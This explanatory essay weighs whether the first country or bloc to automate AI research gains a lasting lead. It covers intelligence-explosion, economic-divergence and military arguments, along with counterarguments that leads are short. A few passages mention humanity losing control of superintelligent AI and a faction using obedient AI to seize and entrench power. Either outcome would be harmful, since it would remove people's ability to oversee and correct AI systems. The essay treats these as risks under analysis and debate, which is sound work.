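# Will the civilisation that speeds up AI research come out ahead?

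## What the claim says and what it assumes

Companies and governments, above all in the United States and China, are competing to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence, in what is commonly called the AI race. One claim about this race is that AI systems will soon do much of the work of AI research, that AI progress will become far faster as a result, and that the country or bloc where this happens first will gain a lead nobody else can close. If this is right, a head start of a few months could decide who holds power for a very long time.

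People who make the claim mean different things by it. Some mean a richer economy, while others mean the ability to disarm every rival. The claim also combines several predictions, and the evidence for some is much more developed than for others.

### AI research automation

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) came out of a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. The report defines AI research and development as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems, and divides it roughly into two jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas deserve computing time. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs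 and put together datasets. The report counts any use of AI that speeds this work up as automation, from a coding assistant to a process that AI systems drive from end to end.

Some automation in this broad sense already exists. One researcher at the workshop said that on well-chosen tasks AI models could do in half an hour what would have taken him hours. An employee of an AI company said he used internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built alone. OpenAI has announced the goal of building a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Some observers see this automation as the start of a feedback loop, while others think it is closer to the switch from paper to spreadsheets.

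Progress in AI comes partly from software and partly from hardware. Software progress means better algorithms, training methods and data, which get more capability out of the same machines. Hardware progress means better chips, and more of them. Developers use computing hardware, or "compute", to train models, run them and test new ideas. AI systems that took over research could improve software without waiting for new chip factories, but they would still need compute to test their ideas. Tom Davidson, who studies these scenarios at the non-profit Forethought Research, said in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that a company could run thousands or millions of copies of an AI researcher, whereas today perhaps only "double digits" of top people drive the biggest innovations. But he considered limited compute the strongest objection to the idea that so much extra labour would produce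 runaway progress.

Runaway progress of this kind is called an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI progress so much that years of it take months or less. Many who expect one think it will lead to superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar, roughly AI that matches the most competent humans across all cognitive work.

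AI that speeds up AI research is different from AI that speeds up science in general. Mint's *With an eye on America, China is beefing up its AI-controlled labs* reports that in early 2026 China's premier, Li Qiang, visited an autonomous laboratory in Shenzhen that searches for medicines, and said that such innovation was "the key to winning the future". A country could do very well in a contest over that kind of research without its AI ever improving itself.

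### Which civilisation, and ahead in what sense

"Civilisation" most often means a country. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that proponents of racing usually have the US government in mind as the actor. Other writers mean an alliance. In *The free world must prevail* (2024), part of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted "a healthy lead of democratic allies".

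Sometimes the actor is a company, and the country is only its home. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a pitch deck in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Such a lead helps the home country only if the company shares what it has or the government can make it share.

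In its widest sense, "civilisation" could mean humanity. There would then be no rival, and the question would be whether people in general do better when AI research speeds up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a related distinction between self-interest and morality. A nation might have a selfish reason to race, but the claim that it *ought* to win, under a morality that counts everyone, also assumes that its victory would be much better for the world.

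"Ahead" is just as ambiguous. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, separates two ideas that are often confused. A first-mover advantage is an initial, time-limited lead in AI capability, in its use across the economy, or in infrastructure. A decisive economic advantage is a lead that reinforces itself. Better AI leads to wider use, which brings in money and experience that help make the AI better still, until the follower can no longer restore the balance by its own policies in any period that matters. In his simulations, Sytsma sets a threshold for severe cases at a hundredfold gap in income between the two sides.

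A still stronger version is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough for "complete world domination". This goes well beyond Sytsma's economic version, because a country might pull far ahead economically while its rivals kept armies, and perhaps nuclear weapons, that it could not safely challenge.

"Ahead" can also mean better off than if nobody had hurried. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show how this differs from beating a rival by writing out the racers' own reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better by cooperating. A state gets 4 points if it races alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both race, and 0 if only its rival does. (Only the order of these numbers matters.) Racing gives a state 4 points instead of 3 if its rival holds back,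 and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. So both race, and each gets 2 when it could have had 3. Even on the assumptions of people who favour racing, then, hurrying can be the best reply to a rival and still leave both sides worse off than restraint would have.

A lead can be measured as a time lag or as a capability gap. The time lag is the number of months a follower needs to reach what the leader has now. The capability gap is how much better the leader's systems are than the follower's at one moment. At a steady pace of progress, the two grow or shrink together, but if progress speeds up, the gap can become enormous even though the lag stays the same. If AI progress ran at ten times its ordinary speed, for example, a lag of six months would contain five years' worth of ordinary progress. Much of the claim's plausibility comes from this arithmetic.

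### From Good's machine to the Action Plan

The idea of machines that improve machines is older than the idea of states racing to build them. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that once people had a good enough machine, they could have it design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. He thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race.

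The better-known version begins with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) defines this as a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. People often leave out that condition. The argument considers only humanity as a whole and its machine, not competition between rival powers.

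Bostrom added rivals to Good's idea of an intelligence explosion in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he defined the term "decisive strategic advantage". He also used "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. With these two terms, he turned Good's explosion into a question about the rivals' relative positions when it happens.

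Governments came to talk about first movers for different reasons. China's State Council issued a national AI plan on 20 July 2017, partly to build "China's first-mover advantage" in AI (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). The council aimed to match the most advanced countries by 2020, reach a world-leading level in some technologies by 2025, and make China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan. It also acknowledged that China had no major original results in areas including basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. The council wanted a fairly traditional lead in science and industry, and none of its three targets concerned AI that does AI research.

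American analysts noticed the 2030 date. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, called the goal "attention-grabbing" but pointed out that China's technology companies had been investing heavily well before the government set any targets. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of arms-race arguments, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in a 2018 report that whoever led in AI first would gain compounding advantages that rivals could not overcome. *America Needs a More Ambitious AI Strategy* (2019), in the magazine Palladium, discussed how America would respond to China. Its writer found separate agency plans on the White House's AI site but no single strategy, and mentioned that Senator Chuck Schumer had proposed a $100 billion fund for AI research.

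Aschenbrenner combined the two lines of thought in 2024. He applied the idea of an intelligence explosion, from the tradition of Good and Bostrom, to the rivalry between the United States and China, and concluded that whoever led on superintelligence would have "a decisive military advantage". Later that year, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recount, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

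In July 2025 the Trump administration made the race official policy. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by stating that the United States is in a race to achieve "global dominance" in AI. It compares this race to the space race and says the country and its allies must win it. The introduction argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits. Later, the plan names limited and slow adoption, especially in large, established organisations, as today's bottleneck. Both points differ from the strong claim because neither depends on AI that improves itself. A politician's talk of winning and dominance is therefore weak evidence that the speaker expects an intelligence explosion, or has considered one.

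### The five links

Amadori and colleagues call the strong version of the claim the "dominance doctrine". They set out its reasoning in stages, along with the assumption that the builders of a superintelligence will be able to control it. Splitting the claim up a little further gives five steps.

1. AI takes over AI research, which requires systems that can do nearly all of the work, including the choice of what to investigate, and not only the coding.
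2. The speed-up compounds, which requires each improvement to bring the next one sooner, in spite of limited compute and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.
3. The leader keeps its lead, which requires that rivals cannot copy, steal or rediscover its methods before the gap has grown too wide.
4. The lead becomes power, which requires that better AI turn into weapons, industry or wealth before rivals can respond.
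5. The leader keeps control of what it built, which requires that the systems go on doing what their owners intend and that no faction at home seizes them.

A person can accept some of these and reject others. Several experts brought together by Toner and colleagues expected AI to automate more and more research tasks without any explosion. One of their reasons is Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science which says that as some parts of a process get faster, the parts that don't increasingly limit the overall pace. If AI writes all the code but people still have to think up new research programmes, progress can go only about as fast as those people. The participants also disagreed over whether AI that excels at AI research would be much good at anything else. It might first need large amounts of data from each new field, or slow trial and error in the physical world. In that case a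 company could fully automate its own research while the world outside changed little, at least for a time.

Someone who doubts that an intelligence explosion will happen can still expect a lasting lead. In Sytsma's model, an explosion is sufficient for a decisive economic advantage but not necessary, because experience from wide use and reinvested profits can be enough to widen the gap. The model leaves out loss of control, so its results hold only if the leader's systems stay reliable.

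Amadori and colleagues describe an "extinction doctrine" whose adherents largely agree with the dominance camp about how fast AI will progress and how powerful it will become, but expect humanity to lose control of it. Scott Alexander made a similar point in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. He argued that nobody "won" electricity, cars or computers in a way that permanently changed the balance of power, so talk of a race makes sense mainly for people who expect AI to improve itself very quickly. He added that these people have the most reason to fear that the winner could not control the result. He criticised those who treat AI as just another technology when discussing safety but as the decisive one when discussing delay.

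These disagreements have produced four positions. Aschenbrenner and others who share his view hold that the first to automate AI research will gain a lasting lead, and that democracies should make sure they are first. A second group expects leads to be short and wide use to matter more than having the newest model. The Harvard economist Jason Furman expressed a similar view in Homeland Security News Wire's *Who'll Win AI Race?*, where he said he saw no finish line. A third group regards the claim as a speculative prediction that serves the companies making it. A fourth, which includes Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, holds that racing would harm even the winner, partly because humanity could lose control of AI altogether. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns policymakers of this danger.

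## The case that the first to speed up AI research gains a lasting lead

Most people who expect a lasting lead think the runner-up will trail by only months, or perhaps two or three years. They expect accelerating progress to turn that lag into a wide capability gap.

### How a short lag can become a wide gap

This example uses made-up numbers and is not a forecast. A follower improves its AI software along exactly the same path as the leader, 4.5 months behind. The leader's software takes 4.5 months to double in quality for the first time. At that point, the follower's software has just reached the leader's starting level, so the leader's is twice as good.

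How the edge changes then depends on how long the later doublings take. If each takes 4.5 months, the edge stays at 2x. But if each doubling takes only 76% as long as the last, because better AI does the research faster, the second takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and the ninth about half a month. After nine doublings, or roughly 17 months, the leader's software is 512 times as good as at the start. The follower's is about 17 times as good, because it is where the leader's was 4.5 months earlier. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the last, because ideas get harder to find, the edge shrinks.

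| Length of each doubling | Leader's software after about 17 months | Follower's software | Leader's edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76% of the last | 512 | 17 | about 30x |
| Same as the last | 14 | 7 | 2x |
| 110% of the last | 10.5 | 6.1 | about 1.7x |

The lag is 4.5 months in every row. The edge is 2 raised to the number of doublings the leader completes during the lag, and in the first row the leader completes almost five.

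The first row can't continue for long. Its doubling times add up to 18.75 months, by which point the leader would have doubled its software infinitely many times, so a shortage of compute or the limits of what software can do must stop the process earlier. And once the leader stops improving, the follower arrives at the same place 4.5 months later and the edge disappears. So the arithmetic gives the leader a large but temporary advantage. To make it last, the leader has to do something with it during those months that the follower cannot undo. (Whether real research would speed up like this depends on r, the returns to research effort, which has to be above 1.)

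### From months of lead to decades of weapons

Aschenbrenner proposes using the lead for military research. In *Situational Awareness* he imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best humans, working day and night on new technology. He suggests they could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that pace, a lead of two or three years would equal at least twenty or thirty years of ordinary progress.

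Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead is worth. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and its soldiers had had plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had roughly the same numbers or fewer, but by his estimate its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, with guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. The ground war took 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner likes the example partly because none of the technology was mysterious to Iraq, so his argument doesn't depend on AI inventing anything godlike.

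Unlike Iraq, though, the rivals he has in mind have nuclear weapons, so he also argues that superintelligence would let its owner destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they could be used. He mentions sensors that could find the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones that could sabotage launchers, and robot factories that could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. This is the most speculative part of his case, because he describes weapons that might exist and gives no estimate of how long they would take to build or how well they would work. A country considering a first strike would need to be nearly certain that they would work.

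Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of "mere months" could be enough in a very rapid intelligence explosion, since those months might separate roughly human-level AI from something far beyond it. The leader might not even need new weapons if its systems could hack and shut down a rival's military. Some writers on deterrence think an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems improve AI without human involvement, could give one state a strategic monopoly. They also expect rivals to sabotage any project that comes close.

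Aschenbrenner doesn't take an American lead for granted. In 2024 he pointed out that China had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States had in total, and could already make chips good enough for large training runs. He also thought that spies could easily steal the key algorithms, or a finished automated researcher, from American companies. The first country to automate AI research could therefore start an intelligence explosion in its rival as well as at home.

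He wants a long lead for safety as well as for victory. A country two years ahead could pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to check that it still controlled its systems, while a country two months ahead couldn't pause that long without losing its lead, and would probably race on. His position is therefore more cautious than simply going as fast as possible, but it requires the leader to be willing to give up some of its lead.

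### Amodei's coalition

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, starts from a similar view of AI but puts more weight on alliances. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly, and delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use the resulting advantage to gain military superiority, and would also offer the benefits of powerful AI to any country that supported its strategy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually be better off accepting the offer too.

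Amodei thought the initial advantage in this plan could be "even just a temporary one", which diplomacy would have to make durable. If the plan worked, he thought, it might lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently in the position they held when the Soviet Union collapsed. He called this very difficult. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, called the plan "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to the national security interests of the United States.

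Amodei goes further in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), where he imagines a data centre that holds the equivalent of 100 million geniuses. A government could assign 10 million of them to military strategy, 10 million to making drones, 10 million to weapons research, and so on. He writes that a nation with powerful AI, facing one that is three years behind, could be like Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. Taken literally, the comparison implies that three years of AI-driven progress would match about five centuries of history, which is far faster than the century of progress in a decade that Aschenbrenner describes. But Amodei says "could", and he is writing to persuade legislators, so it is probably better to read the comparison as a sign of how seriously he takes a three-year lag than as an estimate.

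His plan for a coalition has also become more detailed. Members would share chips freely, defend one another against hostile AI, coordinate their safety rules, and reject AI-powered repression at home. He would like the whole world to join eventually. He credits American export controls with much of the current American lead and wants them tightened.

### The Great Divergence as a precedent

A lead could also last because it makes a country rich. For centuries most economies grew at similarly slow rates. Then some countries industrialised and pulled away from the rest, which historians call the "Great Divergence". In 1800 income per person in Britain was about 5 times that in Mali. It is now about 25 times, even though the new technology eventually reached almost everywhere.

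In January 2026 the White House Council of Economic Advisers applied this history to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*. The paper asks whether AI will bring a second Great Divergence if it proves as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. It calls the future impact uncertain and concentrates on what can be measured today, mainly investment, performance and adoption in different countries. Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026) describes the paper's main concern as the growing divide between wealthy countries that can afford to invest in AI and developing countries that may fall behind.

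The growth estimates that the council collected range from a 1% rise in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, to a rise of more than 45%, according to News' *Artificial intelligence could lift GDP between 1% to 45%* (2026). The council's economists thought that events had already ruled out the lowest few estimates, because investment in AI had added 1.3% to GDP at an annualised rate in the first half of 2025. But money spent on data centres counts towards GDP whether or not the AI inside them makes anyone more productive. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth was still small in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff working paper based mostly on analysis from June 2026. They thought that the recent pickup in American productivity probably had older causes. So a second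 divergence, if one is coming, is not yet visible in the productivity figures of the United States, which leads in AI.

Poorer countries may well lag again, partly because automation saves more money where wages are high. If a robot costs $50,000 a year to run, using it to replace a worker paid $65,000 saves money, but replacing one paid $2,000 does not. Poor countries also pay more to borrow, and they have less reliable electricity and fewer existing factories where new machines would be useful. A delay of some years in adopting AI would then work like the lag in the illustration above, leaving a poor country further behind the faster the frontier moved.

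In the Great Divergence, the lasting gap opened between the countries that industrialised and those that didn't, rather than between one country and all the others. Britain industrialised first, but American output is now about eight times as large as Britain's. Several countries industrialised late, including Japan and South Korea, whose incomes per person are now not far below the American level. The history is therefore good evidence that Mali could fall further behind the United States, but much weaker evidence that China would.

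### How one country could outgrow the world

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) examines what it would take for a single leader to pull away from everyone, including its strongest rivals. Davidson was looking for a way to gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. A country would grow until the others no longer mattered economically.

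In recent history, countries' economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling their output about every 30 years. When two economies grow at the same exponential rate, the ratio of their outputs stays the same. Davidson thinks AGI could end this pattern if it automated physical labour as well as thinking. At present, a richer country can buy more machines but cannot expand its workforce at will. With AI and robots, it could use its extra output to buy more artificial workers, who would produce still more output. Its growth rate would then rise over time, which economists call superexponential growth.

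Davidson models a country's output as Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is its starting output, t is time and k is a constant. The economy's growth rate equals k times its current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast and its relative lead widens.

A worked example shows how the leader could pass 99% of world output. Suppose that a leading bloc starts with 60% of the world economy, that everyone else forms a second bloc with 40%, and that the two neither trade nor copy each other. The leader starts out growing at 10% a year, so the smaller bloc starts at 6.7%. The leader's share is 67% after five years and 86% after nine, and it passes 99% shortly before the end of the tenth year. By then the leader's output has grown almost 200-fold, while the smaller bloc's has roughly tripled without anyone there becoming poorer.

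Like the software illustration, this equation reaches infinity at a finite date, so its results for the last months before that date are not literal predictions. By the time the leader passes 99%, its output is doubling in less than two weeks. Davidson thinks machines and infrastructure could plausibly double in "mere weeks" at the limit of technology. He also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much, and if they are right, the argument fails at its first step.

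Davidson then considers what happens when countries trade. If the United States, with about a quarter of world GDP, stopped trading with the rest of the world, the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and, as the larger unit, would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore has to begin with more than half of the world economy to outgrow the rest. Davidson considers this possible, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would bring the United States to about 70%. (A 25% share cannot itself rise eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's did, it would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 73% of the total.) The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

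No country makes everything it needs, however. The supply chain for advanced chips runs through many countries, and to replace the chip-production machines made by the Dutch company ASML, the United States would have to rediscover what ASML knows about making them. Davidson replies that the leader could withstand a separation. If a sudden break cut output everywhere to a third, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half. It could use the threat of a break to negotiate terms of trade that kept it on course for dominance, or it could withdraw gradually. When an economy doubles every year, or every few weeks, a temporary slowdown is a small loss compared with the gain from permanent dominance.

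Davidson also asks whether a company could gain a lasting lead alone. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more physical capital than the rest of the world, which owns about $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion and had nine months before rivals caught up, it would have to double its capital every month, since nine doublings would bring it to $512 trillion. Davidson thought this unlikely because he expected physical capital to take about a year to double soon after AGI. In a later note, he called it more plausible if the company first went through an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

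### The leader would have to stop others from copying

The objection that troubles Davidson most is that technology spreads to rivals. Countries behind the frontier can copy what the leader had to discover, which is how Japan and later China grew faster than the United States for decades. AI has followed the same pattern so far. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Davidson thinks OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce merely by announcing it with a graph of how performance rose as the model got more computing time to answer. When a company sells access to its AI abroad, foreigners can train their own models on the outputs, and when it exports robots, buyers can take them apart.

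Davidson thinks the leading country probably could pull away from everyone else, but only through a hard, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. By default, he expects the technology to spread. American AI would supply huge amounts of thinking, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are elsewhere, and the largest profits would come from combining the two. For example, an American AI system might instruct workers in a German factory on how to build better robots. Those robots would then be in Germany, where they could build the next generation. American companies would compete for such contracts, and a government that banned them would make its own country poorer and might lose the business to Chinese companies.

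So the leader has to give up some of its own growth to hold back everyone else's. Davidson sees two ways this might happen. The one he finds most likely is that the United States and its allies extend the existing export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. The other is that a small group seizes power in the leading country, uses obedient AI to run the government and much of the economy, and blocks any trade it wants to. The dictatorship would find the necessary coordination easier, which is a problem for the democratic version of the claim.

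A successful bloc would also have to worry about its own members. If 51 of 100 people with equal shares of the economy can combine to outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later do the same to the other 25, and anyone who foresees this might refuse to join in the first round. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country has less to fear because its government can stop a region from breaking away. AI might also help allies make promises they cannot break. The chips covered by the export controls come from a supply chain spread over several allied countries, so the objection has some force against the scenario he considers most likely.

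### Claiming the solar system

Davidson's second argument is that a country could pull ahead by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. If technology made the rest usable and raw materials did not run short, output could grow about a billionfold. A country that took most of that energy would then have a far larger economy than any country confined to the Earth.

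The leader might not be able to take more than its share. A country with 60% of world output might be able to claim only 60% of the solar system, particularly if the others saw what was at stake and insisted on their part. Its position would then be no stronger than before. It would do better if the first to arrive could claim nearly everything, or if it could reassure its rivals that it would leave their own territory alone. Davidson thinks a winner-takes-all contest in space is plausible but leaves the question open.

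Even a proportional division of the solar system could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country has reached 90% of world output through better technology alone. Eventually it runs out of things to discover, and the others catch up, just as the follower does in the software illustration once the leader stops improving. But if the country has used its years at 90% to take 90% of the solar system, the others can no longer catch up by copying its technology, because it still owns nine times as much energy and material as the others combined. This is the clearest account any of these writers gives of how a brief research advantage might become permanent, although it depends on space industry on a scale that nobody has come near.

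### Why the winner's values might last

Aschenbrenner and Amodei treat the economic stakes as secondary to the question of whose values would survive. Past dictatorships ended through coups and popular revolts, among other causes, and rulers have always needed soldiers and police who might refuse an order. *Situational Awareness* describes a state in which the ruler no longer faces these dangers. Robot police obey one person, and AI systems, aided by nearly perfect lie detection, assess every citizen for signs of dissent. Amodei has much the same worry, and writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* of "potentially permanent forms of autocratic repression". He notes that human soldiers are more likely than a drone army to object to an unlawful order.

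Such a state might still fall to outside pressure, from a richer neighbour or a lost war. But if it had also won the contest in AI, no outsider would be strong enough to threaten it. A government secure against threats from inside and outside could keep its ideology in place for as long as its machines worked. This is why these writers think it matters so much who gets to advanced AI first.

The reasoning applies to any winner, and Aschenbrenner recognises this. He says he favours democracies because they leave room for competition and for correcting mistakes, not because he is sure their values are right. He also expects whoever holds superintelligence to feel a "terrible temptation" to crush opposition, and he can only hope that American institutions would resist it. Amodei proposes safeguards such as a ban on fully autonomous weapons in domestic policing and a requirement that military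 ones respond to courts and legislatures. If a democracy lost those safeguards while gaining a permanent lead, it would not get them back.

### What rivals might do in the meantime

In Davidson's equation, each economy grows at a rate set by its own size, and governments don't react to one another. He calls the essay "speculative and tentative", says he holds its conclusions lightly, and deliberately sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop one from pulling ahead. A growth model can show that a gap would open if every country carried on as before, but not whether they would.

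The worked example suggests that the smaller bloc would have time to respond. The leader's share rises slowly from 60% to 86% over nine years, and only then rises rapidly. For most of that period the smaller bloc is still a large economy with its own armies and perhaps nuclear weapons, and its leaders can make the same projection. They might withhold raw materials, spend heavily on espionage, attack the leader's data centres or threaten war. The faster explosion that Aschenbrenner describes would leave them less time but give them more reason to act early and on poor information.

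*Situational Awareness* predicts that the incentives for a first strike will be "tremendous", at least initially, because there will be limited time before the leader pulls away irreversibly. It proposes offering China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. China would accept limits on dangerous uses of AI in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee that nobody would interfere in its affairs. Amodei's coalition relies on a similar bargain. Under both offers, a nuclear-armed government would have to trust a rival that is about to become strong enough to break its promises, and would have to decide while it still has the means to fight.

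## The case that leads are short and wide use matters more

A second group of writers expects rivals to stay close behind the leader, and thinks a country gains more from using AI widely than from owning the best model. Most of them take AI seriously, but they doubt that a leader can stop rivals from catching up, or gain much power from a better model before they do.

### A race without a finish line

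*The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), by the American law professors Arbel and Tokson, disputes the White House's comparison between AI and the space race. The space race had an obvious end, when one side put a flag on the Moon. Arbel and Tokson see no such moment in AI, where each side will keep adding capabilities. Weapons developed in one country have always spread to others with the means to build them, and Arbel and Tokson expect AI to spread faster. To win for good, they argue, a country would have to use a temporary advantage to conquer its rival, to destroy the rival's ability to do AI research and monitor it continually, or to threaten it with annihilation until it submitted. If officials have this in mind, Arbel and Tokson think they should tell the public.

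This is closer to Aschenbrenner's view than it looks. He also imagines a leader strong enough to disarm its rival, though he would first offer the rival a deal. They disagree over whether AI could make anyone that strong. Arbel and Tokson doubt that even radically advanced AI could neutralise China's nuclear forces, because many of the systems involved have no network connection and are hard to disrupt with cyberattacks. But they accept that superintelligence could bring enormous strategic advantages, and their main answer is that building it before anyone can control it would be reckless. Their argument about finish lines therefore works best for AI that improves gradually.

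The technology writer Dan Wang expressed similar doubts in his annual letter for 2025, which Sam Roggeveen quotes in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*. Wang expected Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones reached superintelligence. He thought the United States might lose its monopoly, as it had with the atomic bomb, unless the advantage was immediately decisive. The atomic monopoly lasted four years, according to the Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*.

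Roggeveen points out that the history of the bomb supports both sides. The Second World War would have turned out differently if Nazi Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built it first, so that race mattered. It is less clear that coming second, third or even fourth mattered as much during the Cold War. He thinks whether AI is a race depends on whether it will be a more important weapon than the bomb, and on whether the United States and China are already in a struggle for survival. The United States didn't use its four-year monopoly to stop the Soviet programme by force, which shows that a leader may let a monopoly lapse but not that it has to.

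Arbel and Tokson also think that a leader often speeds up its followers. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. After OpenAI showed that a new kind of reasoning model worked, DeepSeek took only four months to release its own. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six or seven months behind the US and estimates that the lag would be about twice as long if Chinese companies could not follow American work.

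Some technological leads do last for decades. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the most advanced chips. They explain that both require factories, capital and practical know-how, whereas AI methods spread through papers, products and researchers who change jobs. But AI companies need the chips that lithography produces, so rivals may learn the methods quickly and still lack the chips to use them at full scale.

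### Why AI may not be a winner-takes-all market

Investors have several times seen one company come to dominate a digital market, as Google did in search and Meta did in social networking. Jason Furman, in a Harvard Gazette interview republished by Homeland Security News Wire, says AI companies' share prices and spending are what one would expect if those companies were trying to do the same. He thinks it is far from certain that they can.

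The older companies benefited from network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user as other people join. If your friends were on Facebook, you needed to be there too. A person who uses Claude loses nothing when a friend uses ChatGPT, and Furman says it has so far been relatively easy to switch between them. Arbel and Tokson make the same argument and add that AI laboratories change places on the performance rankings every month. They also cite an internal memo by a senior Google engineer, titled "We Have no Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI". (A moat, in business slang, is a lasting barrier to competitors.)

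Many users care more about price, speed or reliability than about having the most intelligent system. Arbel and Tokson think this gives Chinese companies an opening, because a shortage of computing power has forced them to be efficient. Arbel and Tokson also acknowledge strong arguments on both sides about whether lasting barriers will emerge. Switching might become much harder, for instance, if AI systems ran a company's accounts and could draw on years of its records and habits.

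All this is about companies, and only part of it applies to countries. None of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google has a secure monopoly if customers can easily switch between them, but all three are American. Easy switching still limits what the United States can gain from their success, because competition keeps prices down and foreign customers can move to Chinese models if the American ones become too expensive or come with too many conditions.

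Furman also doubts that most people will need the best model. He compares AI companies to carmakers that raise their cars' top speed from 300 miles an hour to 400 and then 500. A racing driver would care, but for nearly everyone else a car that does 100 is as good as one that does 500. AI companies may therefore be competing for a smaller and smaller group of customers.

Furman makes an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where "the second best just may not work". In these fields a country's security depends on how its systems compare with its rival's. A defender may find nearly all the flaws in its own software and still be vulnerable if the attacker has a better model that finds the rest. He therefore thinks politicians who refuse to slow down because of China are at least partly right.

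His other exception is "certain cutting-edge research", which includes AI research. This weakens the comparison as a reply to people who expect an intelligence explosion. Most people may have no use for a better model, just as most drivers may have no use for a faster car, but the claim only requires that a company automating its research would use its best model to build the next one.

In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five AI races between the United States and China. Inventing better systems is one of them. The others include bringing AI into national security organisations, spreading it through the economy while managing the disruption, and shaping the technology that the rest of the world uses. A country could lead in only some of these races.

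### Ding's theory of how great powers rise

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the fullest historical case that wide use matters. He studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which can improve work in many industries. As Wellisz (2024) explains in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book, Ding argues against the "leading sectors" theory, which holds that countries rise by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries.

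Ding (2024) argues in *The Innovation Fallacy* that a general-purpose technology makes a whole country more productive only after many industries have adopted it, which can take decades. No country has monopolised such a technology during that time, so where it was invented matters less than who puts it to use. Adoption requires many competent engineers, and a country can have brilliant scientists but too few engineers. In his 2023 Senate testimony, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding distinguished innovation capacity, the ability to invent technologies, from diffusion capacity, the ability to spread their use. He thought China's diffusion capacity showed that it was far from being a scientific and technological superpower.

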